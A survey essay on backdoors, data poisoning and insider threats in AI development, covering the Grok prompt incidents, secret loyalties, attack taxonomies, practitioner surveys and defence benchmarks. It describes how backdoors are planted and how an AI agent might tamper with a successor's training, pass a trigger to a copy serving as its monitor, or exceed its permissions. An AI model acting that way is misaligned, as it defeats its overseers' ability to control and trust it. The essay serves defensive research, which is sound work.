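On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation and bypassed the company's review process. It promised to publish its prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

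Both changes used plain-text instructions rather than a backdoor in the weights. Anyone at the company could read and delete the instructions, and the May change had such obvious effects that users noticed within hours. But both changes reached a widely used product without the approval the company required. An insider who could replace a prompt this way might do more harm with one that had subtler effects.

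A third episode shows how hard it can be to interpret an apparent loyalty. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering political questions. Kwon and colleagues mention a deployed model that behaved this way as evidence that the threat is realistic. The essay on schemer motivations suggests that the habit may have arisen by accident, for example because agreeing with the owner correlated with high scores in training. It adds that if accidental loyalties are common, an employee who implanted one deliberately can plausibly blame chance when their name turns up in an audit.

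### Safeguards against theft and against tampering

Limits on outgoing traffic do much to prevent the theft of a frontier model, because a thief has to move a very large file out of the company. They do little to stop someone from tampering with the model, since that person only has to get a small change in and can leave the weights where they are.

Published security standards deal mostly with theft. Banerjee and Aarne write that the think tank RAND has a framework for keeping model weights secret, but that no equivalent exists for protecting their integrity, which means preventing secret changes to them. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also ties its security levels to the theft of weights.

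Anthropic activated its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, again mainly to prevent theft. The standard excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats it covers. The company defines them as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request more access. These insiders are the people best placed to tamper with a model. Some of the controls would still hinder them, especially the requirement that a second person approve access to the weights.

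Anthropic went further in its 2026 plans. With version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, it announced a goal of keeping central records of all essential AI development and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by human and AI insiders. Because this is a goal, it is little evidence of what an insider could do undetected today. The company's sabotage risk reports do consider tampering with later models, but by the AI system rather than an employee. The first report, published in October 2025, put the risk at very low but not completely negligible.

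Forethought lists three protections against secret loyalties and asks how many of them a company has:

1. Nobody can replace a widely used model with one that has different weights or a different prompt.
2. Auditors examine the trained model, both by questioning it and by studying its internals.
3. The company keeps a tamper-proof record of all the data that went into training.

Forethought suspects that frontier companies currently have only the second. If so, an attacker wouldn't need to poison any data. They could fine-tune a copy of the model to be loyal to them and swap it for the audited one, so the deployed weights would never have been audited. Forethought's suspicion isn't based on a survey, but the Grok cases show that at least one company didn't reliably prevent someone from replacing a prompt.

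Replacing finished weights is also the easiest of these attacks to stop. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that companies compute a hash of the approved model, regularly check that the deployed model still matches it, and require several people to approve each release. Requiring a second approver is an obstacle to a lone engineer or someone using a stolen account, but less of an obstacle to an executive both approvers work for.

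A hash is less useful during training, because every step changes the weights and there is no approved version to compare them with. The company could save the weights after every step, but a model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight. Saving 100,000 steps would take 200,000 terabytes, not counting the gradients and other values an investigator would want. Banerjee and Aarne accept that storage is a serious obstacle and call for more research.

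They worry less about direct edits to the weights, which they expect to leave clear signs. Zeroed weights are easy to see, and random noise makes the loss jump. But these edits damage a model rather than implant a backdoor. Hong and colleagues' handcrafted backdoors reduce accuracy only slightly, so they might not stand out. A signed record of each checkpoint would be better protection, since it would reveal any later change to the file, however slight its effect.

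For training data, Banerjee and Aarne recommend storage that nobody can overwrite, a log of every change, and approval by several people before anyone alters a dataset. They also suggest testing the data filters with samples known to be malicious, since someone may have weakened the filters if these get through. Another proposal is to divide work on the filters among separate teams so that few employees understand all of them. This makes it harder to design poison that gets past every filter, but it slows the work and leaves the few people who know the whole system in a stronger position.

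Most of these measures take time, and Banerjee and Aarne doubt that companies will adopt them without outside pressure. A customer such as a government could avoid depending on any one laboratory's security by buying models from several companies and having the models check one another's work. This would fail only if the same attacker had compromised more than one of the companies.

### AI systems that write laboratory code

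Laboratories now give AI agents much of the access that they give engineers. According to a report by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. By November, its model Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that the company added to its codebase. Agents at frontier companies also generate and filter training data, supply the scores used in reinforcement learning and help analyse safety tests, according to the report, and few human employees could have access to all of these.

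An AI agent could become an insider threat in two ways. A person with access to it might order it to tamper with a model, using it as a fast and skilled tool. Or the agent might develop its own goals and tamper with its successor's training to preserve them. Pistillo and colleagues call the second possibility a misalignment cycle, because each generation could pass its goals to a more capable one. A secretly loyal agent would combine the two, using its own judgement to serve a human principal.

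People see very little of what the agents do. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, and that employees read about 50 of them. That implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people read at most one in a million. The figure covers all agent activity, so it doesn't show how many changes to training code a person reviews, and those may well get more attention. But the report also quotes a company admitting that its teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

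No AI agent is publicly known to have planted a backdoor in a later model. Agents have already exceeded their permissions by breaking into systems outside their own companies, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. Secretly changing a successor's goals would require more planning, and the change would have to survive the successor's training and tests.

Security programmes designed for people apply only partly to AI systems. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues note that most US government rules on insider threats refer to "a person" or to "personnel", so they may not cover AI systems. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on what personnel security can teach about AI, argues that conventional cyber security is necessary against outside attacks on AI systems but can't solve the problem of AI insiders. The threat of prosecution doesn't deter a model, and the worst consequence Banerjee and Aarne list for a model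 is being retrained or shut down by the company.

*Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans* describes the risk from AI agents working inside a company as a combination of insider and outsider threats. The agents need broad and detailed access to do their work, as employees do, and they outnumber the defenders, as outside hackers do. But the company can record everything an agent does, put copies of it through the same test thousands of times, and withdraw its access at once, which it can't do with staff.

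Much of this depends on other AI systems to read the records. If the monitor is a copy of the model it watches, it may contain the same backdoor. Forethought warns that an agent could then pass the trigger to the monitor in the text being checked. A monitor from another developer would be less likely to respond to the trigger, but the laboratory would have to let a competitor's model read its most sensitive work.

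## How the main taxonomies classify these attackers

An engineer who adds poisoned documents to a training run is an insider, a data poisoner, and the source of a bad model for everyone who later downloads it. Several published taxonomies cover such attackers. They classify some attacks differently, mainly because researchers designed them to answer different questions, such as what the attacker can change or where a defender can look.

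### Goals, knowledge and six capabilities

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks on predictive systems, such as the road-sign classifier, separately from attacks on generative ones, such as chatbots. For an attack on a predictive system, they record four things:

- **Stage:** whether the attacker acts during training or after deployment.
- **Goal:** whether the attacker wants to make the system unusable (availability), make it give the answers the attacker wants (integrity) or extract information (privacy).
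- **Knowledge:** white-box, grey-box or black-box.
- **Capabilities:** which of the six in the table the attacker has.

| Capability | What it means |
|---|---|
| Training data control | The attacker can insert or change training samples |
| Model control | The attacker can change the weights |
| Test data control | The attacker can alter inputs after deployment |
| Source code control | The attacker can change the training code, including third-party libraries and the random number generator |
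| Label limit | The attacker can't set the labels of the poisoned samples |
| Query access | The attacker can send the model inputs and read its answers |

A label limit is really a restriction, but it allows Vassilev and colleagues to separate clean-label attacks from the rest.

Suppose an outsider posts photographs of stop signs with stickers, and a company's own annotators label them. The outsider attacks during training, aims to violate integrity and has black-box knowledge. They control the training and test data but not the labels. If they instead published a classifier with edited weights, they would need control of the model and the test data.

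The accompanying index of attacks is less consistent. It lists supply chain attacks alongside the three goals, even though supply chain access is a means of attack rather than a goal. An altered model can therefore belong under either integrity or supply chain.

### Six points of entry

Gao and colleagues sort attacks by where the attacker gets in:

1. **Code poisoning:** the attacker changes software that the victim uses for training.
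2. **Outsourcing:** the attacker runs the training for the victim.
3. **Pretrained models:** the attacker publishes a model that the victim reuses.
4. **Data collection:** the attacker places samples where the victim will collect them.
5. **Collaborative learning:** the attacker is one of many participants who jointly train a model, for example on their own phones.
6. **Post-deployment:** the attacker changes the weights in the memory of a running system.

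In collaborative learning, the server that combines the participants' work never sees their data, so it can't check the data for poison. Gao and colleagues put training on encrypted data in the same category as collaborative learning for that reason. Inspecting a model before release doesn't help against a post-deployment attack, because the weights are still clean.

Some taxonomies that classify attacks by entry point describe code poisoning as the attack that assumes least about the attacker, who needs no access to the training data or the model's architecture. But getting a malicious change into a widely used library may be much harder than posting a poisoned photograph online, and a list of entry points doesn't show that difference.

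### Who runs the training, and what the victim can check

*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) distinguishes two degrees of attacker control. An attacker with full control trains the model and can change the data, labels, loss and settings. An attacker with partial control interferes with data collection, and sometimes with labelling, while someone else trains the model.

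The victim's options depend on whether the attacker controls the training or only the data. Guo and colleagues describe defences that work on the inputs a deployed model receives, on the model itself, or on the training data. A customer whose trainer is dishonest can check the inputs and the model. An honest trainer with suspect data can check the training data as well.

An attacker with more control also has less need to disguise the poison. A dishonest trainer can use obvious stickers and false labels because nobody else sees the poisoned samples, while an outsider's samples have to look ordinary. Guo and colleagues point out that studies in which a partial-control attacker uses false labels usually don't consider a defender who checks the data.

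They leave out attacks that change the weights or the architecture directly, which they consider inflexible and of limited interest. This exclusion is hard to justify now that so many people build on downloaded models, whose weights an attacker can edit, as Hong and colleagues did.

*Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) divides attacks mainly by method. Poisoning-based attacks make the network learn the backdoor during training, usually from poisoned samples. Non-poisoning attacks change the network's weights or structure directly. In one example, attackers planted a backdoor in an image network by flipping 84 bits out of the 88 million that store its weights. In another, they attached a small malicious network to an existing one.

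Li and colleagues also describe three situations in which a victim might meet a backdoor:

| What the victim gets from someone else | What the attacker can change | What the victim can change |
|---|---|---|
| A dataset | The dataset | The data, the training, the model and the processing of inputs |
| A training service | The data and the training schedule, but not the model's structure | The finished model and the processing of inputs |
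| A trained model | Everything except the processing of inputs | The processing of inputs, and the model if the victim has the file |

The attacker's power grows from the top row to the bottom, and the victim's shrinks. Li and colleagues conclude that an attack designed for one row also works in the rows below it, and a defence also works in the rows above. For example, a customer of a training service could fine-tune the finished model on clean data, and so could someone who trained a model on a suspicious dataset.

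The rule for attacks assumes that the victim uses the model more or less as delivered, but in BadNets, once the model was retrained on Swedish signs, the attacker could no longer choose which wrong answer it gave. The table also has no row for a developer who trains in-house on trusted data but uses someone else's code, as in Blind Backdoors.

### Language models and MITRE's catalogue

These schemes mostly come from research on classifiers, where each sample has a separate label. A limit on the attacker's control of labels means little for the 250 poisoned documents, because whoever writes a document also writes the text that the model learns to predict.

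Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, describe an attack by four choices:

- **Poison set:** which texts the attacker poisons.
- **Trigger function:** how the attacker changes those texts.
- **Behaviour:** what the model should do as a result.
- **Deployment:** whether the attacker changes only the data or also the training procedure, and whether anyone has to alter inputs later.

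The poison set, the trigger and the behaviour can each be concrete or conceptual. Inserting the letters "cf" is a concrete trigger, while rewriting a sentence with a different grammatical structure is a conceptual one. Making the model output a particular word is a concrete behaviour. Making it insult the user is conceptual because many different outputs would count, so the experimenter needs a function that scores whether each output contains an insult.

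Fendley and colleagues also allow for an identity trigger, which leaves the input unchanged (T(x) = x, where T is the operation that applies the trigger). The attacker can use one trigger in training and the identity trigger after deployment. In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's Ed Wood backdoor, for example, the malicious code had to insert the name only during training.

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue lists techniques that an attacker might combine, with separate entries for planting a backdoor and activating it. *Poison Training Data* covers changes to samples or labels, whether the attacker supplies the data or breaks into the victim's systems to alter it. *Poison AI Model* covers direct changes to weights, training on poisoned data, further fine-tuning and other interference with training. *Insert Backdoor Trigger* covers adding the trigger to an input after deployment. The sticker attack would involve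 all three techniques, so an ATLAS entry doesn't place an attack in a single class.

### Eight cases under six schemes

The table applies the six schemes to cases from earlier sections. A dagger (†) marks a classification that the scheme's own authors made. The other entries apply each scheme's definitions, sometimes to kinds of model the scheme wasn't designed for. The last column gives only the most specific MITRE technique for planting the backdoor.

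| Case | Vassilev and colleagues: capabilities | Gao and colleagues: point of entry | Guo and colleagues: control of training | Li and colleagues: poisoning-based? | Fendley and colleagues: attacker changes | MITRE: technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Training data, test data† | Outsourcing | Full | Yes† | Data only† | Poison AI Model |
| Signature backdoor | Model, test data | Outsourcing | Left out | No | No clear place | Manipulate AI Model |
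| Handcrafted weights | Model, test data | Pretrained models | Left out | No | No clear place | Poison AI Model |
| Blind Backdoors | Source code, usually test data | Code poisoning† | Neither | Yes† | Training procedure | Poison AI Model |
| Batch ordering | Source code (closest), test data | Code poisoning (closest) | Neither | Yes† | Training procedure | Poison AI Model |
| Clean-label attack | Training data, test data, label limit† | Data collection† | Partial† | Yes† | Data only | Poison Training Data |
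| 250 documents | Training data, test data | Data collection | Partial | Yes | Data only | Poison Training Data |
| Secret loyalty | Training data, source code or model | Any | Full or partial | Either | Either | Poison AI Model |

Blind Backdoors fits neither of Guo and colleagues' categories. The attacker changes the loss, which is more than partial control allows, but never runs the training or sees the model.

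The row for secret loyalties contains little information because most of these schemes classify ways of planting a payload, and a loyalty is a kind of payload. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* places ordinary backdoors and secret loyalties at two ends of a spectrum, according to how widely the behaviour activates, so there may be no sharp boundary between them. It is also uncertain which capabilities an attacker needs to plant a loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that poisoning pretraining data alone could plant a sophisticated one, since it may require more precise changes to the model's behaviour than such an indirect method allows.

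### Triggers that the attacker doesn't supply

An attacker doesn't need to control the test data when the trigger can occur in unaltered inputs, as Ed Wood's name and the code formatting in *Poison with Style* can. Vassilev and colleagues' statement that backdoor attacks need control of both training and test data is therefore too strict. Li and colleagues give an example from image classification, in which an attacker assigns a false label to all training images of green cars, or of cars with racing stripes, and the trained model then misclassifies any such car. A secret loyalty also doesn't need an altered input.

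The assumption that the attacker supplies the triggered input persists in newer work. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) makes it, although it separates planting a backdoor from activating it. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) calls the attack scenarios in earlier research "often underspecified or internally inconsistent" and treats two cases separately. In one, the attacker poisons the data and later sends the trigger to a public chatbot. In the other, the attacker can't modify the inputs, and someone else's ordinary use activates the backdoor. The model might then disclose confidential text from the conversation or send a command to another program.

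Limiting an internal system to trusted staff would not make it safe in the second case, which a company might overlook. The kernel developers in AISLE's experiment would be trusted staff, and their normal work would supply the trigger.

Without test data control, the list of capabilities is also the same for some backdoors as for targeted poisoning, in which the attacker makes a model misread a few particular inputs without a trigger. Both need only training data control. Recording whether the attacker, an ordinary user or nobody in particular supplies the trigger would be more informative.

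### BadNets as a data-poisoning attack

Vassilev et al., Li et al. and Abbasi et al. all list BadNets under data poisoning. So does *BackdoorBench* (2024), a collection of standard tests for attacks and defences, although it defines data poisoning as an attack that can manipulate only the training data. Fendley et al. cite BadNets for a definition of poisoning in which the attacker gives the data to a victim, who then trains on it.

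The label fits the BadNets method but not its attacker, who ran the whole training process, and this mismatch has affected how people describe the results. Li and colleagues describe the BadNets attacker as releasing a poisoned dataset for victims to train on. Abbasi and colleagues write that stamping a patch on "a few training images" was enough, although Gu and colleagues poisoned at least a tenth of the training set in their digit experiments. Chen and colleagues' face-recognition experiments are much better evidence of what an attacker can do with a handful of samples.

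Vassilev and colleagues partly allow for this by adding that an attacker can also plant a backdoor through source code control, particularly when the victim outsources training. Recording the method and the attacker's access separately would remove the problem. BadNets would then be data poisoning by a trainer with full control, and Chen and colleagues' attack would be data poisoning by someone who can only add labelled samples.

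### Attacks that change neither samples nor weights

Shumailov and colleagues' backdoor attack trains the network only on genuine images with their true labels. Li and colleagues classify it as a clean-label poisoning attack, which is accurate about the labels, but a defender who relied on that classification would search the dataset for suspicious samples and find none.

Shumailov and colleagues' attack doesn't fit training data control either, because Vassilev and colleagues define that as inserting or modifying samples. Source code control is closer, since it includes the random number generator, but the attacker could also work from the disk or the operating system without touching the training code. Vassilev and colleagues classify dropout attacks, which also tamper with the random choices in training, as model poisoning through the supply chain. So two attacks that exploit the same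 weakness end up in different families, depending on the survey.

*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes a newer attack that is hard to classify. Open language models usually come with a chat template, a small piece of code that puts a conversation into the model's input format. The attacker puts the backdoor in the template and distributes it with the model. The attacker doesn't need access to the training process or the running system, and doesn't change the weights.

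This is an ordinary pretrained-model attack by point of entry, but its method is hard to classify. It doesn't poison training, alter the weights or change the network's structure, which are the only options in Li and colleagues' scheme. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, similarly divides attacks into data, weights and architecture. A user who checked only the hash of the weights would find nothing wrong, so the hash has to cover every file that comes with the model.

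### Choosing a defence

Guo and colleagues' scheme helps most directly with choosing a defence, because it starts from what the defender can inspect. A customer of a training service can rule out methods that filter the training data, and focus instead on those that examine the model and its inputs. If the service keeps the weights, the customer can also rule out methods that need the network's internal activations.

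Abbasi and colleagues classify attacks and defences by the same criteria, which makes it easier to match defences to attacks. They consider data filters effective against many attacks that use false labels and a visible patch. For attacks on the weights, they recommend recording each checkpoint's origin, auditing the file and protecting the hardware.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) separates backdoors from supply-chain compromise. The defenses it lists against backdoors are data provenance records, signed data, scans for anomalies and tests with possible triggers. Those it lists against supply-chain compromise are signed files, loading models in an isolated environment and scanning software dependencies. A malicious checkpoint belongs in both categories, and checkpoint suppliers need both kinds of check, because a valid signature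 doesn't rule out a backdoor that the publisher planted.

### Comparing papers

The capabilities in the NIST scheme are better for comparing studies than the terms "white-box" and "black-box", which different authors use to mean different things. *Deep Learning Backdoors*, a 2020 survey by Li, Ma and colleagues (not the group that wrote *Backdoor Learning*), sorts attacks mainly by these terms. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) also uses them.

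| Source | What makes an attack white-box |
|---|---|
| Vassilev and colleagues | The attacker knows everything about the system |
| *Backdoor Learning* | The attacker knows the training set |
| *Deep Learning Backdoors* | The attacker has full access to the model and the training set |
| Zhou and colleagues | The attacker has access to training or fine-tuning data |
| *TrojAI Final Report* | The attacker can manipulate the training data |

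In Liu and colleagues' 2018 trojaning attack, the attacker has a finished model but not its training data. *Backdoor Learning* classifies this attack as black-box, while *Deep Learning Backdoors* classifies it as grey-box. Zhou and colleagues assume that backdoor attacks on language models are generally white-box, but their table lists many as grey-box or black-box. A comparison of "black-box attacks" drawn from several surveys could therefore include attackers with full access to the weights.

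Even a scheme based on access helps only if people apply it correctly. Abbasi and colleagues classify as dataset poisoning an attack in which a generator makes a different trigger for every image. Li and colleagues note that this attack also requires control of the training loss, which makes it much less of a threat in practice. *BackdoorBench* would classify it as "training controllable" rather than data poisoning. Comparing its success rate with that of a data-only attack would be unfair, because the data-only attacker does not control training.

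Definitions of the measurements matter too. Fendley and colleagues found that some authors use "stealthiness" for poison that is hard to detect and others for using little of it. They propose measuring efficiency, persistence after further training, and the stealth of the data and of the model separately. Guo and colleagues distinguish two poisoning rates:

α = poisoned samples / all training samples

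β = poisoned samples in a class / all training samples in that class

The choice between α and β can reverse which of two attacks appears to use more poison. Chen and colleagues' sunglasses attack used about a sixteenth as much poison as Turner and colleagues' attack with 75 clean-label images when measured by α (0.0095% against 0.15%), but about seven times as much when measured by β (11% against 1.5%).

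### Assigning responsibility

Gao and colleagues' points of entry correspond fairly well to jobs in an organisation. In a typical company, the people who approve software packages could guard against code poisoning, and those who choose checkpoints could guard against attacks through pretrained models. The data team would handle risks from data collection, contract managers would handle those from outsourcing, and the operations team would handle attacks after deployment.

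Insiders don't fit this arrangement. An engineer on the training team may control the training data, source code and model, and also have query access. Listing all four capabilities is correct, but it puts the engineer in the same category as a cloud company with full control and leaves out the engineer's knowledge of the company's filters and tests. Each team in the company might also protect its own entry point without anyone considering a person who could use several.

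Banerjee and Aarne think that AI companies may underestimate insiders in the later stages of training. A company using Gao and colleagues' list would need to add its own record of who can reach more than one entry point and which of those people also help approve releases.

The NIST scheme, by Vassilev and colleagues, covers attacks on the machine learning itself and refers attacks on the surrounding platform to conventional cyber security. If an intruder steals an engineer's password and uses it to poison a dataset, the scheme covers the poisoning but not the theft. ATLAS can connect the two, because its entry for poisoned training data includes attackers who have already broken into the system. If the attacker is an employee using their normal permissions, the record of the attack would not include a break-in.

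ATLAS is most useful to people investigating an incident. They may find a suspicious trigger in a model's inputs long before they know whether someone poisoned the data, changed the loss or edited the weights. Since MITRE lists activating a backdoor separately from planting it, they can record what they have found without guessing how the backdoor got there.

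## The attackers that studies assume and the access that exists in practice

A threat model can be precise and still include access that few real attackers have. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) examined the six most studied attacks on AI systems, including data poisoning and backdoors. They asked 271 people who build such systems at work whether an attacker could get the access that each attack needs.

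### What practitioners reported

Grosse and colleagues recruited volunteers between April and July 2023 through social media, professional chat groups and personal contacts. About half had models in production, and a third worked at companies with fewer than 50 employees. Each described a single project. The percentages in the table are out of all 271 participants, including some who skipped questions.

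| Part of the system | Open to third parties | Closed to third parties |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 6.6% | 71.6% |
| Model weights | 7.7% | 75.5% |
| Inputs to the deployed model | 39.5% | 48.1% |
| Model outputs | 49.1% | 37.0% |

Only 4.7% of participants, about 13 people, reported that outsiders could access both the training data and the inputs. An attacker needs both kinds of access to poison the data and later supply the trigger.

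That figure probably understates the risk, because it counts only direct access to the finished training set. Among participants whose training data was closed, at least 42% took 1% or more of it from public sources such as the internet, and 17% took more than half. An attacker could poison such data at its source, as Carlini and colleagues showed with expired domains. The 4.7% also leaves out backdoors with naturally occurring triggers. It leaves out insiders too, since "third party" here means someone other than the company's employees and clients.

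### Too much control over data, too little attention to checkpoints

Grosse and colleagues compared these answers with 32 backdoor papers from an earlier survey. In 20 of the papers, the attacker altered 10% to 30% of the training data, and in the other 12, the attacker altered less than 10%. But fewer than 11% of participants took between 10% and 30% of their data from public sources. About 20% took a smaller share, and 30% took none.

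The assumption of 10% to 30% is even more generous than this comparison suggests. A company that gets 80% of its photographs from the web may collect them from thousands of sites, and an attacker might control two or three of those sites. The survey measured how much data comes from places that outsiders can reach, which is an upper limit on what any one outsider could change.

Attacks that need less data threaten more companies. Grosse and colleagues calculate that an attack requiring 5% of the training data could apply to up to 40.6% of survey participants' models. Chen and colleagues' sunglasses attack used only about 0.01%, and experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that the number of poisoned samples often matters more than their share of the training data. The survey is therefore a good reason to distrust experiments that poison 10% of the data, but not to dismiss data poisoning.

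Research has paid less attention to some kinds of access that attackers may have in practice. Almost half of the participants (48.1%) fine-tuned models from third parties, and only 24.3% said they used no such models. Twelve of the 32 papers studied a victim who fine-tunes someone else's model. A backdoored checkpoint can reach such victims even if they guard their own data well. Even more participants (88.8%) used open-source code, but Grosse and colleagues found few studies of attacks through software libraries.

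The survey doesn't show how carefully people check the models they download. At an industry meeting described in *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025), one participant said it is an open problem to verify that a downloaded model comes from its stated author and hasn't been tampered with. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) recommends checksums, digital signatures and tests in an isolated environment.

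Grosse and colleagues put their margin of error at around 6%. That calculation is meant for random samples, but their participants were English-speaking volunteers, mostly at companies based in Europe or North America. Participants could also report only the access they knew about. People who worked only with products such as ChatGPT were not eligible, so we can infer little from the results about companies that build on an online language model. Such companies have become much more common since 2023.

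The access figures from 2023 are old, but two later surveys don't replace them because they asked about other things. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) found that professionals with a background in security were more likely to worry about attacks on AI, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference. It had only 12 participants, some of them recruited at a conference in 2023. *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality* (2026) surveyed 185 people in the EU about data quality and regulation.

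### What papers on defences assume

Papers on defences also have to assume an attacker. In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 defence papers published between 2018 and 2025, nearly all from nine leading conferences.

The typical attacker in these papers is fairly crude, able to give samples false labels and using a visible patch as the trigger. The two most common test attacks are BadNets and the blended triggers of Chen and colleagues, both from 2017. The newest of the five most common attacks is from 2021. Papers rarely test clean-label attacks. The usual poisoning rates are 1% and 5%, lower than in most of the attack papers that Grosse and colleagues examined.

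Studies often assume that the defender, on the other hand, has substantial resources. Many defenses need extra models, which the defender may have to train from scratch, or clean samples from the original training set. Some need examples of poisoned data. A person who downloads a checkpoint may have none of these. Abad and colleagues suggest that researchers instead assume the defender has data that resembles the training set, which would be easier for a downloader to collect.

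An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the backdoor to evade it, as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did against Neural Cleanse. About 58% of the papers considered such an attacker (55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences), though considering one does not guarantee a hard test. These figures contradict the claim in the review's introduction that researchers "almost never" test defences against adaptive attackers.

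How much an attacker can adapt depends on their position. Unlike an employee who knows the release tests, someone who poisons public data can't keep revising the backdoor. Souly and colleagues point out that this attacker has to choose the poisoned samples before the defender can inspect the data and the model. The defender could then use a method that didn't exist when the attacker made the samples.

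An attacker who doesn't know the defence can still choose good samples to poison. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) presents a selection method and argues that tests that poison random samples can greatly underestimate how vulnerable a model is.

### Fifteen defences tested again

Abad and colleagues then ran 15 defences against five attacks, on three image datasets and four network architectures. They tested each defence at its default settings, on clean data and at poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%. The nearly 2,800 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing time.

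The table shows average results at a poisoning rate of 1% on CIFAR-100 and the much larger ImageNet. With no attack and no defence, the four networks averaged about 80% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 69% on ImageNet.

| Defence | Approach | CIFAR-100: clean accuracy | CIFAR-100: attack success | ImageNet: clean accuracy | ImageNet: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metasift | Picks out clean training samples | 12.3% | 22.7% | 70.8% | 0.2% |
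| Spectral Signatures | Removes samples with unusual internal features | 57.9% | 63.5% | 16.0% | 84.6% |
| NAD | Fine-tunes with a second network as a guide | 64.5% | 33.2% | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| I-BAU | Tries to unlearn the backdoor | 40.2% | 24.6% | 2.1% | 0.9% |

Someone choosing a defence from the CIFAR-100 results would probably pick NAD, but it made the ImageNet networks useless. Metasift ruined the CIFAR-100 networks but worked almost perfectly on ImageNet. 73% of the reviewed papers tested only on MNIST or CIFAR-10, which are easier than both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

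Attack success alone is not enough to judge a defence. On ImageNet, I-BAU cut the backdoor's success rate to below 1%, but only because the network could no longer recognise anything. Yet only 48% of the papers at AI conferences and 39% at security conferences reported clean accuracy.

An attack can also fail when there is no defence. Narcissus, the one clean-label attack in the experiments, succeeded less than 2% of the time on undefended ImageNet networks. A paper that reported only the success rate after the defence could make any defence look effective against Narcissus.

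Results also varied by chance. In ten repetitions of one CIFAR-100 experiment, the attack success rate fluctuated widely for more than half of the defences. Three methods didn't finish within ten hours on some tasks, but only about 5% of the reviewed papers reported running time.

Abad and colleagues acknowledge that the default settings probably made some defences look worse than they are, so the ImageNet failures may partly reflect poor tuning. But a company facing an unknown attack would have the same difficulty choosing settings. The experiments cover only images. They also use existing attacks rather than ones designed against each defence, so they don't measure how much an adaptive attacker would gain.

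### One data filter, two victims

A defence that works as its paper claims can still be useless to a victim who lacks the access it assumes. *SCR* (2026) describes a filter for poisoned images and states that the defender must have the whole training set, control the training and have a small set of trusted, correctly labelled samples. The attacker contributes data but has no control over the training.

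Suppose a car maker collects 10,000 photographs of road signs, of which 100 have stickers and false labels. A filter of this kind finds 95% of the poisoned photographs and wrongly discards 2% of the clean ones. It removes 95 poisoned and 198 clean photographs, leaving 5 poisoned ones among 9,707. A backdoor is still possible, but an attacker who needs 100 poisoned photographs to get through now has to place about 2,000, twenty times as many as without the filter.

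A delivery company downloads a classifier that someone else trained on the original 10,000 photographs, so the backdoor is already in the weights. The company runs the same filter on 1,000 clean photographs of its own that it will use for fine-tuning. The filter discards about 20 harmless photographs, and the sticker still works on the downloaded model. Fine-tuning might weaken the backdoor, but it would do that without the filter too.

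Asking the publisher for the training data wouldn't solve the problem, because a dishonest publisher could send a clean dataset or could have edited the weights by hand without using any poisoned photographs.

The table extends the comparison to other victims. "Yes" means that the victim can try the defence, not that it will succeed.

| Victim | Filter the training data | Inspect or repair the weights | Monitor the model in use |
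|---|---|---|---|
| Collects data and trains in-house | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pays a company to train a model | Misses samples that the trainer adds | Yes, if the company hands over the weights | Yes |
| Trains with compromised code | Misses samples that the code creates in memory | Yes, using unaffected software | Yes |
| Fine-tunes a downloaded checkpoint | Covers only the fine-tuning data | Yes | Yes |
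| Uses a model through an online service | No | No | Yes |

Nearly 60% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed work on a finished model, 33% work during training, and fewer than 5% only clean the data beforehand. They recommend more research on the earlier stages, where they think defences are more effective. Such defences would help companies that train their own models, but about half of the practitioners in Grosse and colleagues' survey fine-tuned someone else's. Those practitioners depend on the publisher to have used them for the part of the model they didn't train.

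Monitoring is the only option open to every victim in the table. For language models that carry out commands, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical than filtering, because nobody can guarantee that the pretraining data is clean. A monitor could block a command that downloads an unknown program, whatever caused the model to produce it. It would be harder to write a rule for a payload that looks like normal work, such as a subtle flaw in a program.

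### What a paper should report about its attacker

Readers can compare two attacks only if they know what each attacker could do. *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) describes a single attacker who can poison a victim's training pipeline, and lists large-scale data collection, supply chains and outsourced training as settings where this happens. Readers can't tell from a success rate for this combined attacker whether an outsider who posts images could achieve it, or only a company hired to do the training.

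*Malice in Agentland* (2025) keeps its attackers apart. It studies AI agents, which learn from recorded examples of tasks, and defines three threat models:

- A data supplier gives the developer poisoned examples.
- The developer fine-tunes a model that already has a backdoor, using clean data.
- The attacker alters a web page or a tool's output, and another AI agent that reads it produces poisoned examples for the developer.

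The paper groups its experiments by threat model and lists the benchmark, training data, number of trials and defences tested, so readers can see which attacker each result applies to.

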